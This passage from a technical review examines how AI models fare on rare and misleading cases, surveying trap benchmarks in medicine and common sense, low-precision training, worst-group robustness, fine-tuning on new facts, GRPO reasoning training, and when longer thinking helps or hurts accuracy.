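Five physicians averaged 66%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Larger models generally did better within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, though the largest Llama 3.1 did worse than a smaller one. The better models were also less overconfident, but they still repeated the same answer more often than their accuracy justified.

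These models date from around the end of 2024, when OpenAI's best SimpleBench score was about 42%. Its newest models score twice that, so current models would probably do much better on mARC-QA too.

On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. The physicians averaged 36% on those 20, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73% and DeepSeek-R1 about 52%. The model's accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the physicians found a question hard, although sorting questions by the physicians' mistakes exaggerates the contrast between them and the model.

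Kim and colleagues argue that faulty questions would have made DeepSeek-R1's answers inconsistent, whereas they were usually consistently right or consistently wrong. This isn't convincing, because if the answer key were wrong, a model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong every time.

### Near copies with a different diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) uses pairs of medical cases that differ only in the key evidence. One pair describes a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness and a family history of collapsed lungs. In the control version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the trap version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lungs. A model that relies on the overall picture will diagnose a collapsed lung both times.

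The test has 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues gave them to 17 systems: ten general language models, five medical ones and two in which several AI agents work together. They don't report accuracy on the trap cases separately, but their figures show how often a model that got the control right also got its paired trap right.

| Model | Control right | Both right | Trap right, if control right | Same diagnosis repeated, if control right |
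|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 29% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 11% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 11% | 28% | 43% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 3% | 21% | 37% |
| Lingshu-32B | 28% | 6% | 22% | 54% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the controls but often repeated the first diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that scaling up makes models more vulnerable. They also report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. This second finding fits the table better, since the two larger Qwen3 models repeated the diagnosis less often than the smallest.

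The rate at which a model repeats its first diagnosis can be misleading. The smaller version of the medical model Lingshu did so less often than the larger one, but it was no better on the traps because it gave other wrong diagnoses more often. Stronger models were at most slightly more accurate on the traps.

The controls aren't really ordinary cases either, because Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its main rival were almost equally probable. This helps explain why even GPT-5 got only 54% right. When two diagnoses are nearly tied, a model that slightly favours one disease will often get the control right and the trap wrong. Counting only pairs with a correct control therefore selects for cases where this preference happened to help with the control.

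The trap questions seem sound. Physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%. Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also served as judges. A pair stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed that the new evidence supported the new diagnosis. These models could often confirm the new diagnosis when given it, but they seldom reached it themselves after answering the control correctly.

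Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes Qwen3-32B check the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, using lessons from 853 training cases. The system raised accuracy on the controls from 40% to 69%. Among traps whose matching control the model answered correctly, accuracy rose only from 29% to 35%.

### Are these just trick questions?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* notes that some AI sceptics took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent. A natural objection is that real users rarely ask such questions. Someone with a dirty car knows they have to take it to the car wash, and no doctor will have a patient who can walk and talk but has no brain.

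Scores on trap questions may be poor estimates of everyday error rates, because Wu's and Kim's teams both set out to expose weaknesses. Some of the questions are also hard for people, and the physicians scored 66%. On the everyday scenarios that Li and colleagues chose before testing any model, the best model distinguished the paired versions about as well as the human raters did.

The objection is weaker for MedEinst. A young man with chest pain, a previous clot and a family history of collapsed lungs could easily turn up in an emergency department, and the two diagnoses need different treatment. An AI agent that plans an errand on its own could also make the car wash mistake without anyone asking whether to walk.

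How much this matters depends on how often misleading cases come up. Suppose one case in 1,000 is misleading, and a model fails half of those and 1% of the rest. Misleading cases then account for about 5% of its errors. If a newer model fails only 0.1% of ordinary cases but still fails half of the misleading ones, their share rises to about a third. The trap tests can help estimate the failure rate on misleading cases, but only records from actual use can show how common those cases are.

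## Experiments on model size, numerical precision and data balance

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text and training method at once, so comparing released models can't show which change helped with rare cases. Researchers can find out by training models themselves and varying one thing at a time, although they can usually afford this only with small models.

### Training with less precise numbers

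Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 16 requires less computing power, but it causes rounding errors because a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. Developers usually judge such methods by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged over a whole test set.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested whether this average hides damage to rare facts. They invented people with random birth dates, employers and other details, and divided them evenly into nine groups. Each biography in the first group appeared once in the training text, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, reaching 256 in the ninth. Because the details were random, the groups differed only in frequency. They then trained the same small network with 16-bit multiplications and with a simulation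 of NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA.

The 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many appearances of a fact to reach the same recall (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50), although its loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text, it needed 1.52 times as many (1.35 to 1.71), and its loss was 2% higher. Some of the gap came from rounding while the finished model answered questions. When it answered with 16-bit arithmetic instead, the factors fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

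This delay was roughly the same for common and rare facts, but by the end of training it mattered only for the rarer ones. At a factor of 1.32, 256 appearances teach the model about as much as 194 would have without the delay, which is still enough to learn a fact, but four teach it only about as much as three. In the biography-only text, the 4-bit model's final recall was 11 to 12 percentage points lower for facts that appeared two to four times, and within 1 point for those that appeared at least 32 times. Earlier in training, the gap had been largest for more common facts. In the web text, where facts took more repetitions to learn, the largest final gap was 17 points, for facts that appeared 32 times.

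The average loss reflects little of this because common facts dominate it. Half the facts in the biographies' test text belonged to people who appeared 256 times, and both models recalled those. For facts that appeared one to four times, the 4-bit model typically gave the right words only about half the probability that the 16-bit model did. When all facts were averaged in proportion to their frequency, the 4-bit model's probability was only about 4% lower. The test set for the web-text models contained no biographies, so the loss on it couldn't directly measure recall of these facts.

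Rounding errors act partly like random noise in the signal used to adjust the network's weights. Using 4-bit arithmetic only in the stage of training that computes this signal raised the loss by just 0.1%, but the model still needed 1.13 times as many appearances. Adding random noise of the same size and pattern to 16-bit training raised the number needed by almost as much, to 1.11 times.

The remedies Lu and Zhang tried improved loss more than recall. Their version of NVIDIA's published method removed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the delay in recall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not improve recall of rare facts that had appeared only before the switch.

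Their largest model had 97 million parameters, and it is unknown whether the delay grows or shrinks in models thousands of times larger. The comparison at equal loss is also less certain. When they compared the 4-bit model with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-bit model with the same loss, the factors were 1.25 and 1.22, but for some measures of recall the intervals included no delay. So a 4-bit model may recall fewer rare facts partly because its overall loss is slightly higher.

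Lower numerical precision can do more damage. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models whose weights could take only three values. Some learned many facts and then lost them, ending up with as little as 6% of the factual capacity of a 16-bit model. Again, the models were only modestly worse on the usual measures.

### Removing weights from image classifiers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) made networks smaller by deleting up to 90% of their weights during training on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. They trained 30 networks at each level of deletion. Average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9% with half the weights deleted, and was still 72.6% with 90% deleted.

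At 90% deletion, the most frequent label changed between the full and the reduced networks for about 10% of the test photos. Even the full networks got only 39.8% of these photos right, compared with 81.2% of the rest.

In one study, 85 participants judged that 44% of the affected photos required telling apart very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other photos. They also judged that 59% of the affected photos showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Many of the affected photos were therefore unusual or difficult, but in some cases the apparent damage was a different answer for a photo that had a poor label or showed several objects.

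The method also picks up photos whose two most frequent labels were nearly tied. Converting networks to 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the most frequent label of 2,019 photos, compared with 5,136 at 90% deletion. Many of those labels would probably have changed with any new set of networks.

In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, storing a model's weights as less precise numbers did slightly more uneven harm than deleting weights when both left the same average accuracy. One 8-bit method and deleting 30% of the weights each left average accuracy at 76.46%, but the 8-bit method significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 categories, while the deletion changed that of 68. Hooker and colleagues concluded that lower precision does less uneven harm, but they based this on heavy deletion, which affected 637 categories.

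### Waterbirds on land

If nearly all the ducks in the training data are on water, a photo of a duck in a forest is both rare and misleading. The Waterbirds dataset recreates this situation by pasting most birds onto matching backgrounds and a few onto mismatched ones. Researchers sort the photos into four groups, by kind of bird and background, and report accuracy on the worst group. A similar test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which few of the blond people are men.

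Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups extra weight in training and found that larger networks did worse on them than smaller networks. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all their training data.

The extra weight works on a small network because the network can't fit every training photo, and the weights determine which mistakes add most to the loss. A larger network that has memorised the exceptions makes no training mistakes for the weights to act on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found this memorisation, with perfect scores on rare training examples and poor scores on rare test examples.

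*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, by Alan Pham and colleagues, found that larger models did not do worse on the worst group with ordinary training. Networks pretrained on other data improved with size on the worst group in Waterbirds and in a language test, but not in CelebA.

The two results are compatible, because Sagawa and colleagues also found that both small and large networks did badly on the rare groups without the extra weight. The harm in the earlier study was therefore that large networks didn't get the benefit that small ones got from the extra weight.

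The experiments also differed in which part of the model they made larger. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds test, every model received the same features from one fixed image network, and the larger models only combined them in more ways. They could therefore memorise more, but they had no better description of the bird. A larger pretrained network can supply better features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compared two networks of the same design on photos of cats and dogs where fur colour usually indicated the species. The network trained from scratch learned to rely on colour, while the pretrained network relied more on the animal itself. But the pretraining data had included labelled cats and dogs, which gave the pretrained network a head start on this task.

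### Newer tests with larger pretrained models

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, repeated the comparison with pretrained models of 3 to 101 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the training data contained the two classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, in suitable proportions. Otherwise, larger models did about the same or worse on that group, most clearly in a test of identifying toxic online comments.

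Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) compared a much wider range of sizes in *$A^2$*. They trained a simple classifier on the output of DINOv2 image models with 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The table shows how errors changed from the smaller model to the larger one on five tests with misleading backgrounds or unfamiliar surroundings. The ratios and odds are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

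| Test | Worst-group errors | Average errors | Error ratio | Odds of being right, worst group | Odds of being right, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.3% to 7.2% | 11.3% to 2.2% | 2.4 to 3.3 | up 4.8-fold | up 5.7-fold |
| Spawrious O2O | 28.3% to 22.3% | 19.5% to 12.2% | 1.5 to 1.8 | up 1.4-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Spawrious M2M | 75.0% to 47.6% | 33.4% to 20.3% | 2.2 to 2.3 | up 3.3-fold | up 2.0-fold |
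| Cats and dogs | 44.0% to 23.2% | 40.2% to 21.4% | 1.1 to 1.1 | up 2.6-fold | up 2.5-fold |
| Animals (worst class) | 36.8% to 24.1% | 16.8% to 9.4% | 2.2 to 2.6 | up 1.8-fold | up 1.9-fold |

The larger model made fewer errors on the worst group in every test. Measured by odds, the worst group improved more than the average in two tests and less in three, so the results don't consistently show that size helps less with these cases. The ratio of worst-group error to average error still rose in four of the five tests. The average includes the worst group, so the ratios would be larger if the comparison used only the ordinary photos.

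*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports less favourable results for two other families of image models, which it tested on a version of Waterbirds using a method that corrects for backgrounds. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, the odds of a correct answer rose 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold on the worst group, compared with 2.1-fold and 2.4-fold on average.

Rammohan and colleagues found that in all five model families trained on images without labels or captions, the smallest model directed the largest share of its attention to the main object. Larger models therefore don't seem to improve by focusing more on that object. Using a small model to choose which parts of an image to focus on and a large one to interpret them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3%.

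Balancing the data can raise worst-group accuracy nearly as much as enlarging the model. Retraining only the last layer of the 21-million-parameter model on equal numbers of examples from each group raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.7% to 90.4%. A model about 50 times larger reached 92.8% without this retraining.

### Repeating rare examples

That last-layer method requires someone to label the groups first. A simpler approach is to show the network examples from the rarer class more often, or equivalently to give them more weight. LaBonte and colleagues found that in long training runs on the celebrity photos and the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy with this approach collapsed until it was no better than without the adjustment. They think the networks memorised the few rare examples they were repeatedly shown. Stopping training early seemed to prevent the collapse.

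Discarding common examples avoids the repetition. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA data and got a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with extra weight on rare examples. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. But a large network trained on all the data had the best average error, so discarding data raises error on common cases.

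Discarding common examples at random can also remove rare ones. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. When LaBonte and colleagues randomly discarded landbirds to balance the classes, they lost most of the few landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Discarding some common examples and repeating some rare ones worked better than either method alone on two of the three datasets.

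More emphasis on rare groups doesn't always help even those groups. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) increased the emphasis in steps and found that average accuracy fell throughout, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked at a middle setting. An exactly equal mix of groups may not be necessary either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the accuracy of a simplified classifier for nearly 118,000 mixes of four groups. The equal mix scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes scored above 91.8%. The paper's experiments on images and text also found uneven mixes that did about as well as equal ones.

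For facts, the timing of the repetition seems to matter. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) repeated a small share of the training examples for a small language model. Repeating them at the end of training reduced false statements, but repeating them at the start did not change the final rate of false statements.

### Whether the gain reaches other rare cases

Repeating one person's birthday in training can't teach a model anyone else's, but a habit such as checking the whole picture might carry over to new cases. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) trained a model on more images of rare concepts. The model was about 6 points more accurate than comparable models on a test of rare categories, with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy on rare cases therefore improved with little or no loss of accuracy on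 common ones, but the results don't show whether concepts that received no extra images also improved.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading image, such as someone holding an umbrella on a sunny day, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining. They fine-tuned two models on computer-generated images of most of these kinds and tested them on kinds left out of training.

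| Model and training | Right on new kinds of misleading image | Right on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2, misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2, misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

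The gain clearly extended to new kinds of misleading image. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, but they could also have learned to reject the most obvious answer. Random guessing would score about 41% on these questions, so many must have only two or three options, and rejecting the obvious one would often be enough to get the right answer. Learning to do this would also explain why the models got worse on ordinary images, much as some language models became too cautious on the matched versions of the car wash question.

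If all errors do equal harm, the trade is worthwhile only when it reduces total errors. Training on misleading images alone does so only when they make up more than about 30% of cases for Llama and 24% for Qwen. Including ordinary images in the training lowers these thresholds to 23% and 19%. Misleading images were far rarer in the tests that supplied the originals. The researchers confirmed only 124 among nearly 56,000 questions, although they checked only the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. In most uses, this kind of training would therefore increase total errors, and it would be worthwhile only if errors on misleading images did much more harm than other errors.

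## Fine-tuning, reasoning training and longer thinking

Training on misleading images is an example of *fine-tuning*, in which a developer further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of data, using a smaller, chosen set. Developers can also give a language model reasoning training or let it think longer before it answers. All three methods can raise average scores, but they help with different kinds of hard cases, and each can make some answers worse.

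### Teaching new facts late

If a model can't answer a question about a rare fact, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on that fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the model's accuracy on facts it could already answer questions about. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, each question 170 times, using ten sets of example questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten sets.

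The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped as accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. With longer training it learned them, and accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many it had learned.

Accuracy fell most on easy questions. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the highly known test facts right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% once it had learned all its examples. Accuracy on test facts that the original model hadn't known rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%, as one would expect if learning one obscure fact does little to help a model answer questions about another.

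Fine-tuning worked better for half-known facts, which the model could recall with some sets of examples but not others. Training on half-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other half-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. The model had probably already stored the half-known facts and got better at retrieving them.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts left out of the training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak.

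The damage depended on the names in the new facts. Facts about invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, even a million new facts did almost no damage. This suggests that the errors came from new facts interfering with similar old ones, not from the model running out of capacity.

Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy's answers cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a small model rare facts without much damage, but only facts that someone thought to include in the training set.

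### Preference examples that are too hard

Another common kind of fine-tuning shows the model two responses to the same request and trains it to favour the better one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on the hardest of these examples made models worse. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half the examples and tested how well those models predicted the preferences in the other half. Mostly the same examples were hard every time.

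Including the difficult examples in training lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4% across four models. But examples that are too hard for one model can still be useful to a larger one. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of examples, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%.

Some of the hard examples may have had the wrong response marked as better. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the two responses in the hardest 40%, which didn't help. That makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a third of them could have been, since swapping would then have corrected that third and made the rest wrong. The win rate also comes from a general set of requests, so it doesn't measure how leaving out hard examples affects hard requests.

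### When every answer fails

Reasoning training has a more direct problem with hard examples. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

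If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers includes both right and wrong ones is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed group, 8 answers | Mixed group, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
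| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |

The model therefore learns from a problem it solves half the time about thirteen times as often as from one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO does give rare successes more weight, though, because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. A single right answer among eight gets about 2.6 times the weight that each right answer gets when four of the eight are right. The extra weight only partly makes up for how rarely such groups occur.

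In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) tested whether training on hard problems helps small models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. Some models trained on all five levels and others only on levels 1 to 3.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on hard problems when it trained only on easier ones. It solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on the easier set and 24.9% after training on the full set. On level 5, it solved 14.9% and 12.5%, respectively. Training on a random selection from all levels, the same size as the easier set, gave worse results than training on the full set, so the benefit came from leaving out hard problems rather than from training on fewer problems. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% overall with either the easier or the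 full set, but training on the easier set took about 45% as many steps.

The differences are only a few points, and some failures came from answers that hit the length limit. Yadav and colleagues expect the trend to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, because those models could solve enough hard problems to learn from them. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits the finding that larger models can use harder preference examples.

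### New abilities or more dependable ones

GRPO learns from the model's own successes, so it may only make a model better at what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a long dispute over this by giving models many tries at each problem before and after reasoning training.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 tries at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only the first.

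Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one try, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The trained models also failed every try on more problems, and the originals could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

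The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 answers improved the trained model's results only slightly.

One explanation, given in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that training reduces the variety of a model's answers. If a correct method is rare, few groups of sampled answers include it, so training seldom reinforces it, and it can disappear as the model settles on other methods. The paper proposes ordering the problems so that the model has some successes to learn from before it reaches the hardest ones.

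Other researchers replied that reasoning training adds abilities that the usual measure hides. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model failed in all 256 tries. Training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight tries raised the score at 256 tries above the original model's, presumably because later tries at those problems sometimes succeeded.

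*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their original versions as the number of tries grew, while a smaller model's lead narrowed. But the paper tested at most 16 tries, and Yue and colleagues often saw the original versions overtake the trained ones only after many more.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, made the widest comparison so far, testing 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters against the versions they started from. The originals could already reason at length. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, getting finished answers right, and solving problems for which the original finished eight answers, all of them wrong.

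When the length limit was tight, the trained models improved mostly because they finished more of their answers. With a longer limit, the original models closed most of that gap without further training. When the limit was already long enough for the original models, the trained models gained mainly by answering correctly more often. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the original solved, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

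Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only about five still appeared to show a new ability after Yang tried them again or read the solutions. Yang also looked at problems that the original model solved one to four times out of eight. In 26 cases the trained model's success depended on a decisive step, and each of those steps also appeared somewhere in the original model's answers. The original model often wrote the right step but failed to carry it through.

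Yang notes that another group reported new abilities after much longer training, but among these 20 models, those trained for more steps solved hardly any more new problems. The definition is strict, since a problem doesn't count as new if the original model reached its length limit on any try. Even 32 billion parameters is far fewer than the largest models have. FrontierMath scores can't settle the question for models that large, because each new model may also have started from a better original.

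*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly makes existing abilities more dependable, but may add new ones on problems just beyond what the model can do. For someone who asks a question once, a rise in the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 60% is as useful as a new ability. The dispute over whether training adds abilities matters more for problems the model never solves, which may make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

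Another way to reach those problems is distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did widen the range of problems the small model could solve. The small model no longer has to find the first right answer itself.

### Where longer thinking helps

In *MediQAl*, a test of 32,603 questions from French medical exams, Bazoge (2025) compared questions that mainly need recall with questions that mainly need reasoning. GPT-4o sorted the questions, mislabelling 8.4% of the 858 that were checked. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, ordinary models scored on average 5.5 points lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions. The gap was only 2.2 points for models built to reason at length.

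Several small reasoning models lower these averages because they often reached their length limit before answering and did badly on everything. Comparing related models is more informative. The error ratios and odds here are calculated from the published scores.

| Ordinary model to reasoning model | Errors, recall | Errors, reasoning | Error ratio | Odds of being right, recall | Odds of being right, reasoning |
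|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 35.0% to 25.2% | 45.4% to 29.4% | 1.30 to 1.16 | up 1.6-fold | up 2.0-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8% to 30.9% | 41.3% to 36.2% | 1.22 to 1.17 | up 1.1-fold | up 1.2-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B to its R1-distilled version | 53.4% to 54.0% | 61.7% to 50.8% | 1.15 to 0.94 | about the same | up 1.6-fold |

In all three pairs, errors shrank faster on the reasoning questions, whether measured by the gap, the ratio or the odds. This is especially clear in the Llama pair, which did not improve on recall but improved a lot on reasoning. In comparisons of larger models with smaller ones, the error ratio usually rose.

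On questions with several right answers, the average gap also narrowed, from 5.6 to 2.0 points. On open questions, it was nearly the same for ordinary models (7.8 points) and reasoning models (7.3 points). But this average again mixes very different models. The gap fell from 13.7 points for GPT-4o to 8.3 for o3.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each pair differs in training as well as thinking time. Changing the effort setting of a single model isolates thinking time better. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind something else. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. At medium and high effort, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on chains of length 1,024, where the model had begun to give inconsistent answers at low effort.

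At twice that length, the model at high effort still scored 94% on the original problems but only 65% on equivalent versions of them. More thinking moved the point where the model began to fail but did not remove it.

Thinking longer helps little when the model has missed something in the input. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual search problems. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per problem. Claude Fable 5 gained nothing at 31 times the cost. Thinking longer also helps little when accuracy is already high. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at low effort and 94.6% at its highest effort.

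### Where longer thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer thinking would lower accuracy. In one, the model is told it has an apple and an orange, given several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without thinking, but only about 85% to 90% when told to think at length.

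In another task, models predicted students' grades. With more thinking, some moved away from sensible assumptions and relied on features that seemed relevant but weren't. Showing them a few worked examples largely fixed this, presumably because the examples, unlike further thinking, gave them evidence of which features mattered.

The researchers also compared the longest and shortest of five answers to each question. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But the LessWrong forum post *inverse scaling in test time compute* points out that a confused model may write more and also get the answer wrong, so the length may not cause the errors.

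This objection is strong for DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy didn't fall when the researchers asked it to think longer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy did fall, which is better evidence that the extra thinking caused the drop. The instruction to think hard may have suggested that the question was harder than it looked, though. On logic puzzles, asking Opus 4 to think longer improved its accuracy, although its longest answers were again less accurate than its shortest.

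The harm also depends on the model and the kind of distraction. OpenAI's o3 improved with more thinking when the distractions were pieces of code, while Opus 4 got worse. On the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones, longer thinking did little harm to any of the reasoning models.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractions to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the added text resembled the question but didn't help answer it. Longer answers were less accurate here too, though confusion could again explain both the length and the errors.

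Reasoning training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With the same kind of distraction, rewarding right answers raised the small Qwen3-4B model's average score from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4.

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after every reasoning step and made them answer. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21 points, but a real system couldn't do this without already knowing the answer. Some of the gain also comes from chance, because a model that wavers between options will sometimes hit the right one. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, since models abandoned right answers more often on open questions, where lucky guesses are less likely, than on multiple-choice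 ones. Stopping early without knowing the answer saved time but didn't prevent the errors.

### Do 2026 models still show the harm?

Longer thinking helps on some hard cases, but the gains are uneven and often small. The clearest case is in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical apparatus shown in images. Moving from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 right answers to 16. That drop is probably too large to be chance. Sol's results also varied by topic, rising from 40% to 100% on pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on a task about stress in materials. Each topic had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two answers.

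Other reports that longer thinking lowers scores are weaker. *Reveree* (2026) tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.448 at the highest setting, but those scores match 15 and 13 successes out of 29, so the decline could easily be chance. Two OpenAI models did best at their highest setting.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that AI agents often solve more tasks at higher effort but fail some that they solved at lower effort. Some of these failures would happen without a change in effort, since an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will sometimes fail on a second run at the same setting. These studies also don't repeat the apple-and-orange task, so it is unclear whether the newest models would still fail it.

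### Which hard cases each method helps

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning can teach a model rare facts it lacks, and it has to teach each fact separately. Reasoning training and longer thinking can at most help a model recall a fact it has partly learned.

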